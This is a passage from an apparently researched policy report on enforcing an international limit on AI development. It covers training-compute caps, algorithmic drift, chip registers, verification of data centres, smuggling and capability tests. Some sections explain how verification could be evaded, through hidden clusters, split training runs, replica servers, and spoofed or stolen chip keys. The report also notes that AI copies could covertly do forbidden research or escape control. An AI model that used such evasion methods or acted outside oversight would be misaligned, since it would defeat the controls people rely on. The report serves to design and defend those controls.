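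The other way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of that time they spend on useful work. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform up to 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A thousand of them working at 40 percent of that speed would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines for AI developers accept both methods, according to *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a briefing by the law firm BCLP. Having two methods is useful for a treaty because an inspector can compare the results and question a state that declares a small model when its chips ran for three months.

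Training computation is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. As it increases, a model's errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly, a pattern that researchers call a scaling law. Practical skills improve less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Early versions could hardly add or multiply, but arithmetic scores jumped when training computation reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

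### A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, has published a detailed proposal for a cap on training computation. The proposal aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft text, which is written for a hypothetical coalition led by the United States and China.

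The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts, along with its training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Models that existed before the agreement are exempt, whatever their size. People may keep using them and train them further, but no post-training run may exceed 10²³ FLOP.

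The exemption exists partly because governments could not have enforced a ban on using existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Large modifications are easier to restrict because they still need a lot of chips.

MIRI deliberately set the cap below the amount of computation that leading developers were already using. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. A run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. MIRI believed that no model at the time was dangerous in the relevant sense, but it wanted a safety margin, partly because it expected training methods to improve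 in the year or two before any agreement took effect.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips, which favours a high cap. The lower threshold of 10²² FLOP had to be high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week at full speed to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

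MIRI says "nobody knows" how much computation a dangerous model would take. Scaling laws don't settle the question, because they assume that training methods and data stay the same and predict only a model's error in guessing text. Nobody has a reliable way to infer from that error what the model could do in the world. MIRI acknowledges that its numbers are gambles. It is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10²² FLOP will remain too little even if somebody secretly improves those methods afterwards.

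MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right choice is to brake. That is a good argument for a low cap, but not for choosing 10²⁴ FLOP over 10²³ or 10²¹. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start regulating at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was also partly arbitrary, but both sides knew the effects of an explosion that size.

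### Thresholds that trigger scrutiny

The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025 also uses a training computation threshold, but for a milder purpose. Crossing it would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could then order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. A model that passed the audits could go ahead, however large it was.

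An error in the threshold matters less here than under a ban, because if the threshold is too low, some harmless models undergo unnecessary audits. The auditors must make the difficult decision instead, but Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests of AI models are immature. They quote the UK's AI institute as saying that such tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

Existing laws also use FLOP thresholds as triggers. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). The model then counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Developers can contest this classification, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The EU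 amended the Act in July 2026 but did not suspend the obligations on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

American thresholds are ten times higher than the European Union's. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, used the same threshold. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, also uses 10²⁶ operations and counts those used in later fine-tuning.

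| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | 10²² | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties, with more for the largest companies |

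The EU has already had trouble keeping its training-compute threshold up to date. France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. But in April 2026 it had still not committed to an update, even though tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

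In Europe, the pressure is to raise the computation threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models has to keep rising. A treaty cap meant to hold AI below a fixed level of danger would have to fall, because each year developers can do more with the same computation. Negotiators would have to agree on which purpose the limit should serve before they discussed a number.

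### How fast the unit drifts

Researchers call the improvement in methods behind this drift algorithmic progress. If it cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor g each year, a cap that is meant to hold capability constant must fall at the same rate:

cap after t years = original cap ÷ gᵗ

Using models from 2012 to 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that g, the factor by which the training computation needed for a given capability falls each year, is about 3. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall ninefold in two years, to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, to keep capability at the same level. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar rate in terms of hardware. A model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024.

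More recent estimates are mostly higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used results from 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then compared models within three of Meta's Llama families. Meta had used the same methods and data for every size of model in a family, so any difference in capability came from computation alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points (k) for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computation. The best models were gaining 0.297 points a year beyond what their computation explained. To gain that much from computation alone, a developer would have to multiply computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

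The answer is sensitive to k, which is based on only twelve models. Taken separately, the three model families imply yearly factors of 5, 4 and 20, and Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50. They were suspicious of the family that produced the factor of 20 but found no strong reason to drop it.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a simpler method. For each level of capability, it found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with record-low computation, and fitted a line through them. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgment. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a researcher who worked on both of the Ho studies, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, and adds that this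 guess might change from day to day.

The table applies these rates to MIRI's thresholds. The last column gives the time until a training run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no permission, could produce a model as capable as one that initially required a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | 10²⁴ cap after two years | Years until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
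| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²² | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 |

The threefold figure is probably too low for current models, because its data end in 2023 and concentrate on the main training run. The 60-fold figure may be too high under a cap, because it measures how quickly later developers catch up with a level that others have already reached. Some of them probably caught up by learning from the larger models' outputs. A cap would prevent new large models, although developers could still learn from the exempt ones.

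*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect slower drift. It compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the Transformer's advantage was greater in larger runs. Part of the apparently steady improvement in methods may therefore have come from developers using those methods at ever larger scale. If so, a cap on scale would itself slow the drift.

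Epoch AI calculates that these results imply an improvement of about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, it would take almost six years before a run of 10²² FLOP could match a run of 10²⁴ today. But Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the estimate depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. It adds that the experiments left out improvements in data and post-training. The finding is more reassuring about home computers than about runs just under 10²⁴ FLOP, since 10²⁴ is already about three times the computation used to train GPT-3.

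Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the threefold rate. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were as big an improvement on at least some tests. A committee that lowered the cap on a fixed schedule could fall two years behind after one such discovery.

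The drift also differs between countries. At Epoch AI's rate, a state whose developers are six months ahead in their methods gets about three times as much from each operation. The United States had a similar problem with Soviet nuclear tests until its engineers could measure them on site. The equivalent for AI would be comparing the two sides' training methods, which are among their developers' most valuable secrets.

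### What the count leaves out

OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5. According to *AI software progress*, OpenAI used a smaller model and put more effort into post-training. Ho and colleagues score GPT-5 at 2.65 on their scale of capability and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a gap about as large as a year's progress by the best models. A cap on training computation set between the amounts used for the two models would have allowed GPT-5 while banning GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is more capable.

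Post-training is hard to limit because a small amount of computation can greatly improve a model. MIRI proposes a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for it. Negotiators would still have to decide whether five runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model count as one breach or as five lawful runs. In the EU, by contrast, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only after using a third of the computation that went into the original, according to the Commission guidelines summarized in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For a model at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, a third is about 33 times MIRI's limit.

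A limit on training computation also leaves out inference, so it doesn't count the computation a model uses when it gains capability by running for longer. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose control of AI, suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might need large clusters that a treaty would already be monitoring. That would help only while inference needs that much computation. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so monitoring everyone who might run it is a much larger job than monitoring training. A separate cap on inference would also become looser over time, because the computation needed to solve a given problem falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates this fall from changes in the cost of running open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

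Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities for about 3 percent of the computation. The EU's counting rule adds the larger model's computation to the smaller one's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge. This is sensible if one company owns both models, but harder to apply if a developer has collected millions of answers from a rival's public service. That developer may not know how much computation the rival used and has good reason to hide where the answers came from.

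Synthetic data, which is training material generated by an AI model, raises a similar problem. The EU counts the computation used to generate it, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. But a developer may discard most of the data and use the rest to train several other models. Somebody then has to decide how much of the computation to count toward each model.

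A treaty that limits training computation must define "operation". Chips can work with numbers of 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and calculations with shorter numbers are faster but less precise. If a treaty counted operations in 16-bit equivalents, an 8-bit operation might count as half, and a developer could fit twice as many under the cap. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, prevents this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the plain number of operations, whichever is higher.

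The formula may also give a lower figure than a count of the operations the chips perform. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can raise the work per weight and token from six operations to eight. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula would then measure about 1.3 × 10²⁴ on the hardware. It is also unclear whether to count failed attempts and trial runs, since most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found no agreed standard for any of this.

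A good counting rule could settle the disputes about bits and repeated calculations, much as "standard displacement" settled the argument over fuel. In these examples, those disputes change the total by at most a factor of two, which is less than most estimates of one year's drift. Better definitions would not help with inference and post-training, where even an exact count can be a poor measure of what the model can do.

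### Defenders' replies and what they cost

Most defenders of FLOP thresholds accept these problems. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that regulators should use a threshold as a filter to decide where to look more closely, and should have a mechanism for updating it. This is reasonable for a domestic law. In a treaty between rivals, though, the threshold would no longer limit anything by itself, because the decision would depend on a second test that both sides would have to trust.

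Another reply is to adjust the thresholds often. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for yearly reviews and for changes as often as every couple of months. In MIRI's draft, the head of a new technical body can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China, the Council's first members, each have a veto, so either could let an emergency cut expire. Under the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, a majority of a 15-member council decides instead. This removes the veto, but the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them on their own AI industries.

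The European experience suggests that even widely expected changes take time. About eight months passed between Bertuzzi's two reports without a commitment from the Commission. At Epoch AI's rate, the computation needed for a given capability would have fallen nearly fivefold in those months.

Lowering the cap also makes compliance harder to check. As the computation needed to train a dangerous model falls, smaller groups of chips become worth monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, but they doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

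Starting with a low cap gives more time, but MIRI concedes that setting it lower than necessary would mean giving up a great deal of useful AI. Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks of their agreement, including losses to industry, the end of the American lead in AI and the risk that inspections leak sensitive information.

MIRI's main answer to drift is to restrict the research that causes it. Its draft would prohibit work on more capable general AI methods and keep a list of approved training techniques. Inspectors would check that runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP used only these techniques, so an unfamiliar method in one would be evidence of forbidden research. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and a government would struggle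 to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing their absence.

If the restrictions on research worked, they would remove the strongest objection to a FLOP cap, because the same amount of computation would produce roughly the same capability from year to year. They would also be the most intrusive part of the treaty. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and admit that powers to track researchers could serve authoritarian governments. A better training method can begin as a few pages of mathematics, which are as easy to hide as an exploit. Once others know the method, it can't be disabled with a patch the way an exploit can. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

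The restrictions also depend on the researchers being people. Barnett warns that the restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. A government could then truthfully report that none of its listed scientists had worked on better training methods, while copies of an exempt model did that work on chips approved for ordinary inference.

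## Can chips and data centres be counted instead?

A limit on a country's stock of AI chips would also restrain that sort of automated research, because even an exempt model needs chips to run on. While a training cap limits the amount of computation in one project, a stock limit restricts how many operations per second the whole country can perform, whatever it uses the chips for.

A country that runs 10,000 H100s all year at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed performs about 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations. It could use those for a single training run 125 times the size of MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, for 125 runs exactly at the cap, or for inference. A limit on the number of chips restricts the total computation but not how the country uses it. A treaty that limited only the number of chips would have to allow each country no more than about 80 H100s to prevent a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year,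 and that limit would end most uses of AI.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Two set absolute limits on processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at full 16-bit speed. Both also cap the size of a training run. MIRI's draft doesn't limit speed and uses an inventory of chips mainly to make its training cap enforceable.

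### What a register would contain

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires governments to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the rule covers any building with three or more of these servers.

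Within 120 days, each government must submit the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in these clusters, and how they are connected. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

A few declarations would cover most of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025. Inspectors could check the declarations against the chip makers' records. If factories have shipped a million chips and the declarations add up to 900,000, inspectors have 100,000 to look for. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is practical because so few companies can make the parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast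 memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip register of this kind to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium, and rates it feasible in the near term. China also makes AI chips, so its factories would have to open their records as well.

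Negotiators would have to decide which country each chip counts towards, a question they failed to settle for the SS-23 missiles in East Germany. Epoch AI assigns chips to the companies that own them, but an American company's chips may be in Malaysia, and a Chinese customer may be renting them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. A treaty could count chips by owner, location or user, and the totals for the United States and China would depend on which rule it used.

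### H100-equivalents

Chips differ too much for a treaty simply to count them, so researchers usually convert them into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Scher and colleagues define the unit by the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, or on 16-bit numbers if a chip cannot handle 8-bit ones.

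The choice of specification can greatly change the result. The table compares the H100 with the Ascend 910C, an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei, using the makers' own figures. The last column shows how many 910Cs China could own if a treaty allowed each side 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Specification | H100 | Ascend 910C | H100-equivalents per 910C | 910Cs under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
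| 16-bit operations per second | 990 trillion | 752 trillion | 0.76 | 132,000 |
| 8-bit operations per second, whole numbers included | 1,979 trillion | 1,504 trillion | 0.76 | 132,000 |
| 8-bit floating-point operations, or 16-bit if the chip has none | 1,979 trillion | 752 trillion | 0.38 | 263,000 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 128 GB | 1.60 | 62,500 |
| Memory speed (data read per second) | 3.35 TB | 3.2 TB | 0.96 | 105,000 |

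The second and third rows differ because the H100 can process 8-bit numbers either as whole numbers or as floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions and a much wider range of sizes. The 910C gains speed from 8-bit numbers only when they are whole numbers. Developers use whole numbers mostly for running finished models, while training needs floating-point numbers. An American negotiator could fairly argue that the 910C's whole-number speed is relevant and a Chinese negotiator that it is not, and the choice changes China's allowance by a factor of two.

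Memory matters because a chip has to fetch a model's weights before it can multiply them. In training, the multiplication usually takes longer than the fetching, so Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training. When a model answers users, fetching the weights often takes longer. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* applies Epoch AI's method to China's chips and includes a similar warning about relying on operations per second alone.

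Nvidia's H20 shows how much a count of chips can depend on whether they are measured by processing speed or memory speed. Nvidia designed it for China to comply with American export controls, which restricted chips largely by processing speed. Like the designers of the *Ryūjō*, Nvidia kept as much useful performance as the rule allowed. The H20 performs about 15 percent as many operations per second as an H100, but its memory is about 20 percent faster. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China bought around 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s, measured by processing speed. Measured by memory speed, the same chips would be equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s.

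Counting in H100-equivalents also leaves out networking. Ten thousand chips in one hall with fast connections count the same as ten thousand in separate offices, though the first group is far better at training a large model. No single number would be equally fair for training and inference, so the parties would first have to agree which one to limit.

### Checking the declared chips

The simplest check is to visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the register. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how this can fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the group prepared for an inspection by setting up non-working replicas of servers that had already left. Inspectors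 therefore need to confirm that the equipment runs, and preferably have the chip identify itself with a secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer built in.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby embassy or consulate, where staff would examine and return it. This would add little work for data centres. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators already replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults.

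A small sample can reveal quite a low rate of missing chips. If a fraction f of the registered chips has gone, the chance that n random requests include at least one of them is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10 percent of the registered chips are missing, 29 requests give a 95 percent chance of finding out. If 1 percent are missing, the same chance requires about 300 requests. The method cannot detect chips that nobody registered.

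Location checks could make some of these visits unnecessary. A trusted server at a known place sends a chip a random message, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, or about 1,000 kilometres if the signal went through optical fibre. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because networks also cause delays, so each region needs its own servers to confirm that chips are there. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers.

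The check works only on chips that are switched on and connected, so it misses those in transit or in storage. Someone could also evade it by stealing a chip's key, manipulating the delays or taking over the trusted servers. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand a determined government, and they note that owners of existing chips could refuse the software update.

Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a location tool but had not released one by October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in December to add the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, to the annual US defence bill. The act would give the US government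 information about American chips abroad, but it would give China none about chips inside the United States, and it would not cover Huawei's chips. A treaty would need location checks that both sides could run and trust.

### How small a cluster matters

A register is useful against cheating only if a state cannot break the treaty with the chips it leaves out. How many chips that takes depends on the training cap and on how long the cheat is prepared to wait:

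chips needed = training cap ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of full speed × seconds available)

MIRI chose its 16-chip limit partly because 16 H100s would need two years (730 days) to reach its training cap. That estimate assumes the chips use 8-bit numbers at half of full speed, or about 10¹⁵ operations per second each. An H100 using 16-bit numbers would have to run at full speed to match that rate. At a more usual 40 percent of full 16-bit speed, the 16 chips would need five years. The table uses the 40 percent rate and assumes each chip needs about one kilowatt of electricity, including cooling.

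| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | 10 months | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 1 month |

To finish an illegal run within a year, a state would need about 8,000 H100s under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and about 80 under a cap of 10²⁴. Lowering the cap a hundredfold therefore means searching for sites a hundredth of the size. Better training methods also shrink the sites that must be found. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year, a result that takes 8,000 chips today would take 800 next year and 80 the year after.

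Scher and colleagues plan the search around these times. They would register clusters of 10,000 or more chips on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100, each shortly before a cluster of that size could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by their faster estimate. Registering clusters of 16 would take until the second year. This timeline is hard to reconcile with the text of their agreement, which gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above the limit.

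### Finding undeclared sites

AI chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so a large data centre needs a big power supply and extensive cooling equipment. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. It combines the images with permits and company documents to estimate what is inside. Its profile of a site in Nebraska, *Google Omaha*, estimates computing capacity equal to about 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 237 megawatts of power for the computers.

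Satellites can also detect the heat that computing sites give off. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a commercial satellite image, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, that showed where heat was escaping from a 700-megawatt site. But the site was mining cryptocurrency, so a heat image can show that a building is full of computers without showing what kind they are.

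These signs are harder to spot at smaller sites, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it draws about 10 megawatts and may need cooling towers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to roughly nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a tower would make the site stand out from above. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

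Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test in which a computer program correctly identified every data centre above 10 megawatts from satellite images but missed all four below. Four sites is a small sample, and intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, but electricity records also suggest that small data centres are harder to find than large ones. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, few enough that inspectors could conceivably check them one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power.

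More computing power will also fit under the 10-megawatt line as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in 2028. At the site's present efficiency, 10 megawatts supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents. At the efficiency expected for 2028, it would support about 23,000, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months.

A state could also divide a training run among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so it recommends tracking chips rather than looking for data centres. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that spreading a run out is inefficient, so a cheating state would need more chips in total and have to hide more of them from a register. This advantage for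 the register shrinks if developers learn to combine new chips with older, unregistered ones.

Workers are often a better source of information about hidden data centres than satellites. Building a data centre takes electricians, cooling engineers and equipment suppliers, and Scher and colleagues propose interviewing such workers as well as AI researchers. They also propose sending inspectors to factories with unusually high power use, such as aluminium smelters, to check what is inside. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. This gap in the monitoring is fairly small under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, every site in the gap and thousands of smaller ones could break the treaty within days or months.

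### Missing and smuggled chips

Another way to judge the risk is to count the chips missing from the records. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, of which it could trace 15.7 million to particular companies. Most of the remaining 4.5 million probably belong to smaller firms that a determined search could identify. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would still be unaccounted for after such a search, which is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

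Smuggling to China is the best-studied source of missing chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the central estimate, smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

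Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips reported in court cases and the press to have left legal supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers inside China by their likely sales. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is discovered, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 percent.

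Earlier estimates were lower, partly because of the conversion problem. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for that year is about 24 percent higher in chips but 54 percent higher in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried more of the newer models.

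Trade records can reveal missing chips without inspections. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced smaller quantities through Chinese procurement notices and shipping data. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* summarises the routes C4ADS found: purchases by research institutions, shipments through third countries and chains of shell companies.

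It is easier to find evidence of a chip than to locate it. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, but could not tell where they physically were. The makers' records also have gaps. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg reported that a Singaporean company called Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the other 50,000 reached China. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation, found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on compliance with export law.

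Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than 0.5% of its controlled products. That figure covers only smuggling that has reached a court. For scale, 0.5% of 20 million chips is 100,000, and that many H100s in one place could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

Under a treaty, China could list smuggled chips in its register even though exporting them broke American rules, and the agreement could encourage this by promising not to penalise the owners. Chips that a government wants to keep off the register would be harder to count. Smugglers have had to deceive exporters and customs officials, but a government could divert chips from its own factories and control the records that inspectors see.

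## Can a limit be set on what an AI system is able to do?

Chips and computation matter to a treaty only because they help to produce dangerous abilities. A treaty could instead limit an ability directly, for example by forbidding any model that can break into a company's network without human help. This kind of limit, called a capability threshold, would not need to be lowered whenever someone found a better training method. It would cover abilities that come from post-training or extra inference, and it would allow a very large model that is good at translation but poor at hacking.

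MIRI agrees that a limit on capabilities would be ideal. But it prefers to limit computation because nobody knows what a model can do until it is trained, "and by then it might be too late" to contain it.

This objection is strongest for an AI system that might escape human control. A model that merely writes good exploits does little harm while it stays on its developer's servers, so a government could test it there and forbid its release. That would reassure the public more than it would reassure a rival state, which also worries about what the government itself will do with the model. Developers can catch some abilities early by testing partly trained versions, known as checkpoints, but post-training may add others later.

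Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, has proposed a compromise for domestic law. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposed rules would at first apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also exceed a threshold for AI revenue or research spending. Yearly reviews would gradually replace the computation threshold with capability thresholds, since dangerous models will probably need less computation over time.

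### From a test to a threshold

To limit an ability by treaty, the parties need a set of tasks, fixed conditions for attempting them, a scoring rule and a maximum score that models must not exceed. Hacking is one of the easier abilities to test because a program can check whether a break-in worked.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests individual hacking skills, such as finding flaws and breaking codes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 tasks, of which 18 suit a technically minded non-expert, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with more than ten years' experience. A model gets five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each of the eight expert tasks is worth 12.5 percentage points of the expert score, so a single task could decide whether a model crosses a treaty threshold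 set at that level.

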